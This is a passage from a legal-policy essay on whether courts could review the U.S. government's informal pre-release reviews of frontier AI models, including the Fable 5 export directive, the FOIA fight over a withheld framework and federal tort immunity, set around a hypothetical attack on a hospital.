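A spoken go-ahead may be hard to prove, but a decision can be final without being in writing. Whether the go-ahead has legal consequences is a harder question. Under *Hawkes*, it might if it prevented the government from acting against the model later, but the Fable 5 episode suggests that it does not. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described the model as "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch", yet the government removed it three days after launch. "Cleared" may overstate what officials had said, since Anthropic reported only that they had tested the safeguards.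 In either case, the review gave Anthropic no legal protection, so a court would have little reason to treat it as final.

An agency's silence is even harder to challenge than an informal clearance. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific action. Under Executive Order 14409, officials may have a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, but they have no duty to respond. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says it is "anybody's guess" what happens if the 30 days end before testing is finished. Developers could apparently proceed, though they know they might face a backlash.

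Federal merger law shows how silence could have legal force. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the companies may complete the merger. An AI developer gains no comparable right when its 30 days end, because it was already legally free to release the model.

Even a final decision might escape review. The Act excludes decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion, and courts apply this exclusion when they have no meaningful standard for judging the agency. A licensing statute would normally supply one. Without such a statute or a published framework, a judge would have to work out what officials were supposed to check before deciding whether they had cleared a model too easily.

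### The President and the export control exemption

The Act also does not apply to the President. Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census, partly because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final, and so not reviewable, because the President could still change the figures before sending them to Congress. His own action was not reviewable either, because he is not an agency. Similarly, if testers reported to Trump and he personally asked a company to wait, neither the report nor his request would be reviewable under the Act.

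The cyber director's office and the White House science office, which reportedly made the GPT-5.6 request, would probably count as agencies, but a close presidential aide who made the same request would not. A White House unit is usually an agency if it has substantial authority independent of the President. A court applied this test to Trump's DOGE Service in a 2025 ruling summarized by the Department of Justice (2025), and the D.C. Circuit held in 1971 that the science office's predecessor was an agency.

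The Commerce Department is clearly an agency, but Congress exempted its export control functions from most of the Act, including the provisions on judicial review. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on a trade blacklist. The company could not sue under the Act, so it argued that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The court rejected that argument. In 2025 the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt that rarely works. A plaintiff must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition.

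The exemption does not block constitutional claims. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that restricting access to a model through a developer's service would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. A court would first have to accept that such access is speech, which is uncertain.

### The legal basis for the June directive

These limits matter because the department's legal basis for the directive was doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department sends these letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations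 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The rule cited in the letter concerns exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter restricted all foreign nationals, including Canadians, and did not identify any military intelligence use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

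The main doubt raised in the essay is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

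The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Sharing a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

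Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the department's authority at least plausible on its face. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But on that theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein also noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered remote access. The department had a better case for restricting foreign employees who handled the weights.

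The first company to sue over the directive was Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. According to War on the Rocks, Legion argued in its June 23 complaint that no law the government could cite authorized the directive, and asked the court to cancel it. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to cancel.

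### The disclaimers in Executive Order 14409

Anyone challenging the voluntary reviews would have to deal with two disclaimers in the executive order, as printed in the Federal Register. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States, its officials "or any other person". So a developer can't sue under the order over officials keeping a model for 40 days, and the hospital can't use it to sue a developer for skipping the review.

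Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as permission to require licenses; it does not forbid licensing. Section 5(a) preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not violate the order when it imposed a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later. Section 3(c) also covers only mandatory requirements, so officials can make any request that companies remain free to refuse.

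A plaintiff could still use section 3(c) as evidence. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them or that the President validly delegates. If a developer proved that officials had forbidden a release without statutory authority, the officials could not justify their action by citing the order, because the President had already disclaimed that reading of it.

A developer challenging the arrangement would have difficulty proving that officials had forbidden anything. The Foundation for American Innovation called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only. The government would answer that a request is not a licensing requirement and needs no special authority. It would cite the disclaimer in section 3(c) as proof that everyone knew the review was voluntary, so the disclaimer would probably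 help officials more than the developer.

A challenge to the order itself would face another problem. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by several states over presidential directives on mail-in ballots. The Court's reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), was that the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch". Section 3 of the order likewise tells agencies to design a framework that developers may use.

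If officials needed a statute, they would have several imperfect choices. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed laws that a president might use without waiting for Congress. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used the Act to require safety test results. Another part of the Act lets the government give certain contracts priority. Officials could also use export controls, emergency economic powers or conditions on federal contracts. Bullock and colleagues concluded that these laws together could not support a complete licensing system. But a demand for test results under section 705 would leave a record that an informal request does not.

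### Protect Democracy's suit for the framework

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, sent requests for records under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the two White House offices, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It requested the framework's text and asked which companies participate and what legal authority the government thinks it has. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws.

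The agencies produced no records over the next three weeks. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". On September 1 Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington and asked for an injunction. It proposed in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the agencies finish searching by September 15 and produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. It argued that the information would soon be useless because companies release new models every few weeks or months.

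The organization's complaint alleges that the government has not specified a statutory basis for the framework. On the organization's web page, Allen (2026) goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing that the government built the process without "legal authority of any kind". The complaint's wording is more careful, since the government might have a legal theory that it has not published.

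The science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and another official had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. On October 30 the government withheld everything that remained despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

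The government did provide a list of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the 30 records, which run to 60 pages:

| Record | Length | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government communications) |
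| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. It includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The draft predates the final order by more than a week, so it may not reflect the government's final view.

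According to *Bot Mutiny*, the list describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access". If so, officials cleared particular customers in writing. This fits Altman's remark that the government was approving access customer by customer better than it fits OpenAI's statement that it had told the government which customers were participating. But the list does not show which companies received the messages, and some may concern Anthropic. "Cleared" could also mean only that officials had checked a customer's security.

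The government's case for withholding the framework itself looks vulnerable. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, but in August a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps the official spoke loosely, or someone classified the text later. The Exemption 3 claim relies on a 2015 law that protects information companies share about cyber threats, and a set of government procedures does not obviously fit that description.

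Exemption 5 protects discussions before a decision, but the administration has called the framework complete. Officials also went through it with AI companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover papers exchanged with Native American tribes that were pursuing their own interests. AI companies are also pursuing their own interests. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive that officials had distributed widely within the government.

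The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners, since it says the names come from confidential customer lists. But Exemption 4 covers information obtained from outside the government. If officials removed names from a company's list or added their own, the final list would be partly a government decision.

Courts often defer to officials on national security, but not always. In a 2025 ruling summarized by the Department of Justice, a judge refused to accept some claims under Exemptions 1 and 3 because the intelligence director's office had offered little more than boilerplate. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions in Protect Democracy's case yet. FOIA covers only records, so even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would not learn of a spoken request that nobody wrote down.

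### When the evidence is classified

Someone who gets to court may still be unable to prove what officials said. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the relevant department has to claim the privilege formally, and a judge decides whether the claim is justified. The privilege belongs to the government alone, so a developer can't waive it even if the evidence concerns the developer's own model.

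*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows what can happen when a secret is central to a case. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. The project fell badly behind schedule, and in 1991 the Navy canceled the contract and demanded the return of $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it already knew about stealth technology.

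Courts could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court unanimously decided that if the companies could not prove their defense, the government could not enforce its claim against them either. It left the parties where they had been when the lawsuit began. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect the roughly $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

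An AI developer could easily have a similar defense. After the hospital attack, it might say that the NSA had known about the dangerous ability and said nothing, or that a tester had told it the model was below the classified threshold. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". If officials told only a few employees with security clearances, those employees could not simply repeat the result in court.

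The Court limited its ruling in *General Dynamics* to government contracts, so it would not directly govern the hospital's suit against the developer. Courts usually exclude the secret evidence and let the case continue. The developer would then have to defend itself without the NSA's assurance. But the D.C. Circuit has said that a court should dismiss a case if the secret evidence would give the defendant a valid defense, so the hospital could lose because of a conversation it had never heard about.

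The privilege should not hide the fact that an official asked for a two-week delay, or the date of the request, because these would probably reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models. A judge could let a jury hear both facts while keeping the benchmark secret. The government might object that even the date would show adversaries when it had found something, and judges tend to take such objections seriously.

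### What Congress has asked for

Congress has ways to see classified records that are not open to an ordinary plaintiff, but it has apparently made little use of them here. In August, the Daily Signal reported that Representative Lori Trahan had called it "disappointing" that the administration had blocked the framework's release. Protect Democracy alleged on September 1 that Congress had not seen the rules. Since then, no committee appears to have subpoenaed the framework or announced receiving a copy.

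Trahan can't subpoena the framework by herself because that power belongs to committees, which Republicans controlled in both chambers during 2026. A 1928 law lets a small group of members on certain oversight committees request agency records, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether they can sue if an agency refuses.

Congress also had leverage through money and legislation. The legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Members could have demanded to see the program's terms in exchange for renewing the protections. In August the Senate voted to extend them until December 11, while the House passed a spending bill that left out the protections.

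Some members of Congress would prefer a standing duty to report. Tech Policy Press describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Congress would learn about the attack on the hospital, but not necessarily what officials had told the developer before the model's release.

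A later inquiry would also depend on officials keeping their records. In April 2026 the Justice Department advised that presidents no longer had to preserve White House records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which sued, reported that Judge John Bates had ordered the administration to keep complying with the Presidential Records Act. Records under that law can stay closed for years after a president leaves office, so the hospital might get even a preserved email too late.

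### Who could bring a case

A developer would have the best evidence, since it received the calls and emails, and it could easily show that a delay had cost it money. But suing would risk the goodwill of the officials who will see its next model, and the delay might end before a judge could act, as OpenAI's did after 13 days. A court can still hear a dispute that ends too soon to litigate if the same company is likely to face it again, which seems plausible given how often models are released. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designation and won before Judge Lin, but the Pentagon had put that decision in writing.

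An excluded customer has more reason to sue but less information to support a case. Fortune reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller labs worried it would entrench the largest ones. Under *Bennett*, a plaintiff can sue over an injury that an agency causes through its "determinative or coercive effect upon the action of someone else". If a security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview sued, the best evidence of such an effect on OpenAI might be in the 28 messages that the government is withholding.

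Legion's case was easier to explain because it already had access to Fable 5 and could point to the letter that ended that access. A firm that has never had access to a model may not know that officials considered it.

The hospital is in the worst position. Before the attack, it had no reason to challenge a clearance it may not have known about. It could have asked officials to restrict the model, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to take enforcement action is presumptively unreviewable. After the attack, a judge could declare the clearance unlawful, but this would not restore the hospital's systems or compensate its patients. The hospital would need damages for that, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide.

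## Whether the government can be made to pay

A court can order the United States to pay damages only if Congress has agreed to that kind of lawsuit, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Before 1946, Congress had not agreed to lawsuits over the carelessness of federal employees. Victims could sue the employee, who often had little money, or ask Congress for a private bill, a law that paid one claimant. Bruno (2012), in *Immunity for “Discretionary” Functions*, reports that a single Congress received as many as 2,300 of these requests just before the law changed.

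The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) replaced most of these requests with lawsuits. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim money. Under the Act, the United States is liable for torts its employees commit at work if a private person would be liable in a similar situation. State law determines what that person would owe. If a postal truck hits a cyclist in Ohio, the court applies Ohio law as if a private delivery company owned the truck. The government paid about $525 million under the Act in fiscal year 2022 (Contino and Kuersten, 2023, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*).

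The hospital would first have to file a claim with the agency, and could sue if the agency refused it or took more than six months to decide. A judge would decide the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages. A hospital in Toronto would have no claim, because the Act excludes injuries suffered in other countries.

The Act has other exceptions, and the discretionary function exception is the most important. It bars claims "based upon" an official's performance of a "discretionary function", or failure to perform one, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Officials can therefore make a terrible choice without the government owing anything. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and refined it in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991):

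1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy specifically told the official what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. Was it the kind of choice that social, economic or political policy can guide? If so, the government is immune.

If a CAISI tester hits a pedestrian while driving to a meeting, the government may have to pay, because the tester's choice of how fast to drive did not involve public policy. If the tester has time to check a model for only one of two dangers and picks the wrong one, the government is probably immune, because the tester was weighing public risks against limited resources.

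### The Boeing 707 and the polio vaccine

In 1973 a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 flown by the Brazilian airline Varig. The crew landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed more than 120 people. The airline and the victims' families sued the United States, whose aviation regulator had certified the 707 in 1958. They argued that the lavatory's trash container did not meet a fire safety rule and that the regulator had negligently certified the aircraft.

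The manufacturer of a new aircraft had to make sure that the design met the rules. The regulator's officials reviewed the manufacturer's data and made spot checks, but they did not inspect every part. Nothing in the court records indicated that an official had ever looked at the trash container.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government was immune. The agency had chosen spot checks because it lacked the staff and money to inspect everything, and the Court considered that choice a policy decision. The exception also protected the employees who carried out the checks, since they had to decide how closely to examine each manufacturer's work. The Court did not need to decide whether the certification had been careless.

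*Berkovitz* began in 1979, when two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took an oral polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. He caught polio from it and became almost completely paralyzed. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and approving the release of the batch that contained his dose.

Federal rules required officials to obtain certain test data from the manufacturer before licensing a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had issued the license without the data. The family also alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, and that officials had knowingly approved a batch that did not meet the standard. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed because, if the allegations were true, officials had no choice to make and had broken their instructions.

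An informal AI review looks much more like the one in *Varig*. CAISI has a small staff, tests only some abilities and leaves the developer responsible for its product. No published rule requires CAISI to run a particular test or to withhold a favorable comment until it has the results. If it never tried the method the attacker later used on the hospital, government lawyers would say it had to choose where to spend its time. The hospital could not point to a required step that CAISI skipped, so the lack of formal procedure would strengthen the government's immunity.

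A Justice Department lawyer whom Bruno cites wrote in 2011 that only three kinds of claim remained outside the exception: violations of an agency's own rules, complete failures to deal with a clear hazard, and careless driving. An agency that writes precise safety rules for its staff is therefore easier to sue when they break those rules. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to leave everything to staff judgment, even though their testing may be less reliable as a result.

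### Informal pressure on a savings bank

*Gaubert* is closer still to the AI reviews, because it concerned regulators who worked through advice and threats. In the mid-1980s, federal regulators pushed Independent American Savings Association, a troubled Texas savings institution, to merge, then threatened to close it unless its managers and directors resigned. They all resigned, and the regulators recommended replacements and advised the new management on matters as ordinary as hiring consultants and settling salary disputes.

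Thomas Gaubert, the former chairman and largest shareholder, blamed this supervision for the institution's collapse. He sued for $100 million, including $75 million for the lost value of his shares. A lower court had ruled that the exception protected broad policy decisions but not involvement in daily business. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction. It also held that no law prevented the regulators from supervising informally instead of using the formal powers Congress had given them. Their informal advice, it found, served the same policies as the formal powers would have.

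Officials who persuaded an AI developer to wait could make much the same argument. In the earlier example of the delayed model, criminals shut off a city's water before the water company could use the model to find the flaw. The city could argue that officials should have let utilities use the model sooner. But whether early access would help defenders more than attackers is a policy question, and *Gaubert* suggests that the government would keep its immunity even if officials asked by telephone instead of issuing an order.

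The AI officials have weaker statutory powers than the bank regulators had, so a plaintiff could argue that nobody had given the officials this discretion. The argument might help if the officials had forbidden a release, but it would help less if they had made a request, since officials generally don't need a statute to ask for something.

A developer could also try to get around *Gaubert* by proving that officials had violated its constitutional rights, perhaps by threatening it over its public criticism of the government. The appeals courts disagree about whether this works. In *Loumiet v. United States* (2016), a lawyer alleged that banking regulators had retaliated against him for criticizing them, and the D.C. Circuit held that the exception does not protect unconstitutional conduct. The Eleventh Circuit held the opposite in a prisoner's case in 2021. Even the D.C. Circuit's ruling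 would do little for the hospital, because careless testing usually doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights.

### If the unpublished framework contains mandatory steps

The seven-page framework that the government is withholding might change the analysis. It is voluntary according to its title, but a process that is voluntary for developers can still bind the officials who run it. The framework might, for example, require testers to run a fixed set of tests on every covered model and to tell the developer about any critical finding within 48 hours. If an official skipped one of those tests, the hospital's case would resemble *Berkovitz*.

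A secret checklist could in principle serve the same purpose as a public regulation, because *Berkovitz* also covers a "policy" that specifically prescribes what an employee must do. The family's allegation about testing every batch relied on such a policy. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 that the order creates no enforceable rights would not necessarily defeat the claim, since the hospital would be suing under state negligence law and using the checklist only to show that officials had no choice.

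The wording of the instructions would matter a great deal, because testers have no choice if they "must" run a named test but plenty if they are told only to conduct "appropriate" testing. Vague guidance could even make the hospital's position worse, because under *Gaubert*, when an agency's guidelines give an employee discretion, courts presume that the employee used it for policy reasons.

The hospital might have a better argument based on the classified threshold for covered models than on the testing instructions. *Berkovitz* left open a claim that officials had misapplied objective scientific standards, as long as they made no policy judgment in doing so. Suppose the rules require the NSA to designate every model that scores above a certain number, and an analyst records 71 as 17. That mistake involves no policy judgment. But a designation doesn't stop a release, so the hospital would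 still have to show that the correct score would have led someone to prevent the attack.

Officials completed the framework only after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had been released to the public, so a claim about either review would have to rely on some earlier instruction, perhaps a testing protocol at CAISI.

The hospital might also lose before it could find out what the instructions said. Bruno notes that courts usually treat the exception as a limit on their power to hear the case, so the government can seek dismissal at the start. A judge may first allow limited requests for documents, but the government would probably object that the testing rules are classified or, in an extreme case, claim the state secrets privilege. The officials who had failed to carry out a mandatory step would be the people most likely to know it existed.

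### The unlit lighthouse and the careless volunteer

Even without a mandatory step, the government can be liable for carrying out a safety service carelessly. The classic case is *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard operated a lighthouse on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana. The light went out, a tug ran aground, and seawater ruined the cargo on its barge. The owners said the Coast Guard had failed to check the light's battery and wiring or to warn ships that it was out.

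The Supreme Court allowed the claim by a vote of five to four. The Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it chose to do so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it had failed. The government had conceded that the discretionary function exception did not apply, so the Court did not decide how far the exception reaches. The case still helps distinguish a decision to offer a service from carelessness in running it.

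The closest AI equivalent would be a mistake made after the difficult decisions were over. Suppose testers find that a model can disable hospital backups, and their superior decides to warn the developer, but an employee sends the warning to the wrong address and nobody notices. The hospital could argue that the employee simply misaddressed an email and was not weighing any policies. That would be a much stronger claim than one that CAISI chose the wrong tests.

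The hospital would also need state law to impose a duty on someone who had done the same work privately. Many states follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. It covers someone who takes on a service for another person and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the work is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the person who took it on can be liable in any of these circumstances:

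- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The person had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on the work.

CAISI's testing might fit this description, since it serves the developer and partly exists to protect the public. But a missed flaw usually leaves a model as dangerous as it was before, so the hospital could have trouble showing an increased risk. CAISI's tests add to the developer's own, and CAISI does not take over the developer's duty to make a safe product. Reliance is the hospital's most promising argument. If emails showed that the developer had canceled its own cyber tests because CAISI was running some, the review would have left the hospital less protected than no review at all.

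The requirement of physical harm would limit the damages. A patient who died because doctors could not see her records would have a stronger claim than a hospital that lost a month's billing. In *Varig*, an appeals court relied on this kind of rule, often called the Good Samaritan rule, to let the claims proceed. The Supreme Court reversed without considering whether the rule applied, because the discretionary function exception barred the claims either way.

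### When the official's words are the problem

Another exception, for claims "arising out of" misrepresentation, can apply when someone relies on an official's assurance. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple bought a house for $24,000 after a federal agency had carelessly appraised it at $22,750. The house soon cracked, and they sued for the difference between the price they paid and its real value. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate lies, so the couple recovered nothing.

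Private endorsers don't have this protection. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of approval on them. The hospital could try a similar claim against a private laboratory that carelessly certified a model as safe, but the government would cite *Neustadt* if the careless statement came from a federal official.

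The hospital might avoid the exception by suing over the testing instead of the assurance. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), a federal agency had agreed to supervise the construction of a woman's house, and its inspector reported that the work met the plans, but the house had many defects. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because the agency had also supervised the builder carelessly, which was a wrong regardless of what the inspector had said. The hospital would have to show that careless testing harmed it in some way other than through the assurance. That might be difficult if the assurance was all that anyone outside the agency had received.

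Courts have applied the misrepresentation exception more firmly to some kinds of injury than to others. *Neustadt* described misrepresentation as mainly a matter of financial and commercial loss. An injured patient who had never heard of the clearance would therefore have a better argument than a hospital that bought the product because of it.

### Suing the official personally

If the government is immune, the hospital might want to sue the tester or the cabinet secretary instead. Congress largely prevented this in 1988 with the Westfall Act, which gives federal employees immunity from ordinary injury claims for acts within the scope of their jobs. The United States replaces the employee as the defendant, and the case continues under the FTCA.

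The employee keeps this immunity even if an exception then protects the United States. Sisk (2025) explains in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* that the discretionary function exception can therefore end a claim against everyone on the government's side. A tester who sold an exploit to a criminal might lose the immunity for acting outside the job, but a tester who carelessly missed an exploit would keep it.

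The Westfall Act does not cover claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages after they searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court recognized two more kinds of constitutional claim in 1979 and 1980 but has refused every new one since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it made clear that even small differences from the earlier cases may defeat a claim.

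A damages claim over an AI review would be very different from those cases, so a developer that officials had unlawfully threatened would probably not recover damages from them personally. The hospital would have even less chance because it has no clear constitutional claim.

### Invented policy reasons

Sisk, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, argues that courts have made the exception far too broad. His main example is a death at Olympic National Park in Washington State. Staff there had known for four years that a 370-pound mountain goat was threatening hikers, and one official had warned in writing that someone would probably get hurt. In 2010 the goat gored Robert Boardman in the leg and stood over him while he bled to death.

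When Boardman's widow sued, government lawyers submitted a statement that mountain goats attracted visitors. The park's own policy classified them as an invasive species that staff could remove, especially if they endangered people. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2015, holding that a decision need not have been based on policy as long as it was "susceptible to a policy analysis".

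That phrase comes from *Gaubert*. Sisk argues that the Supreme Court used it to limit the exception, but that lower courts have treated it as permission to imagine reasons for a decision. He relies partly on the statute's words "based upon". A decision can't be based on a policy that nobody considered, and a judge who finds an employee careless in that situation isn't overruling anyone's policy.

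The government usually wins under the current approach. Sisk summarizes Stephen Nelson's study of federal trial court rulings from 1946 to 2007, in which the government succeeded about 74% of the time. Its success rate was 69.9% before *Gaubert* and 76.3% afterwards. Sisk also counted 84 federal appeals court decisions from 2014 through 2023. In six, the court found that officials had violated a mandatory duty on at least one claim. The other 78 depended on whether the choice was open to policy analysis, and the government won 69 of them, or 88.5%.

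These figures don't measure the chance that an injured person will get money. Sisk searched for appeals that used particular words about policy analysis, so he would have missed claims that the government settled and some that courts decided on other grounds. A plaintiff who gets past the exception can still lose on negligence. But six of the 15 cases in which plaintiffs got past the exception were mandatory-duty cases, which suggests that a specific instruction could help the hospital considerably.

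The outcome may also depend on the judge. Sisk cites research on rulings by 245 judges between January 2009 and February 2011. Judges nominated by Democratic presidents found that the conduct was not open to policy analysis in 19.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% for Republican nominees. Sisk thinks clearer rules would narrow this gap.

The main defense of the exception is that elected officials and the agencies they oversee should make public policy, and unelected judges should not punish their choices by awarding damages. Contino and Kuersten also describe the worry that officials might decide based on the risk of lawsuits against the government instead of the public interest. If every clearance could lead to a claim for billions of dollars, officials might delay useful models indefinitely or stop testing them. Under *Gaubert*, courts consider the nature of a decision and not what the official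 was thinking, which also spares officials lengthy questioning about their motives.

Bruno replies that the exception is mostly unnecessary because ordinary negligence law would already defeat many weak claims. Bruno would abolish it and instead bar claims for purely financial losses. Sisk would keep it but limit it to policy judgments that officials had actually made.

Sisk's version seems better suited to AI reviews. It would protect an agency that had decided, even mistakenly, to test for biological weapons before testing for hospital attacks, but not an agency whose tester forgot to run an agreed test, even if a lawyer later suggested that skipping it had saved computing time. Courts could tell the two cases apart using records from before the attack, if the agency had kept any. Informal reviews produce few such records, so under Sisk's approach informality would sometimes work against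 the government.

### What Martin v. United States changed

The Supreme Court could have narrowed the exception in 2025 but mostly avoided the question. The case began in October 2017, when an FBI team looking for a gang member raided the wrong house in Atlanta. Agents broke down Trina Martin's door before dawn, set off a flashbang grenade and pointed guns at her and her partner while her seven-year-old son was in another room. The team leader, Lawrence Guerra, said his GPS device had led him there, but he later threw the device away.

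The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the family in 2024, partly because it considered Guerra's preparations discretionary. It had also developed a defense under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that this defense protected the government when an officer's actions furthered federal policy and complied with federal law.

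The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense in June 2025 because Congress itself had chosen to apply state injury law to the government. But it held that a provision allowing some suits over intentional wrongs by law enforcement officers does not override the discretionary function exception. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the exception covers a raid on the wrong house. The Harvard Law Review's *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025) called the decision "vanishingly narrow" and expected confusion in the lower courts to continue.

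Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately that the government is not immune just because its employee had a choice. According to SCOTUSblog, she found it hard to see how using a personal GPS and failing to check the house number involved the policy judgments the exception was meant to protect. Her reasoning would help a plaintiff whose warning went to the wrong email address, but only two justices endorsed it.

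On October 7, 2026, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit again dismissed the family's claims against the government. The panel said its own precedents left it no alternative, but the three judges called those precedents "a mess" and urged the full court to reconsider them (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges*). The panel let the family sue Guerra personally, because a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake and because an armed search of a home is close to the facts of *Bivens*. The family's lawyer told ABC News that he would ask the full court to hear the case (*Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial*, 2026). In late November, the court was still considering whether to hear it, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*.

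A victory for the family would not necessarily help people injured by a reviewed model. The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Supplemental Brief* (2025), filed for the family, argues that the exception exists to protect the making and carrying out of regulatory policy. Deciding how to examine a powerful AI model has a lot to do with such policy, far more than breaking down the wrong door does. The hospital could answer that the administration itself insists it is not licensing models, but a court would probably still see national security testing as government policy.

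If the courts reject the hospital's claim, Congress can still choose to pay. In 1947 fertilizer from a federal aid program exploded at the port of Texas City, killing hundreds of people. The Supreme Court held in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the exception barred the victims' claims because officials had deliberately chosen how to produce and ship the fertilizer. Two years later, when some families had been waiting more than eight years, Congress passed a compensation law under which the government paid almost $17 million.

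## Whether the developer can use the review as a defense
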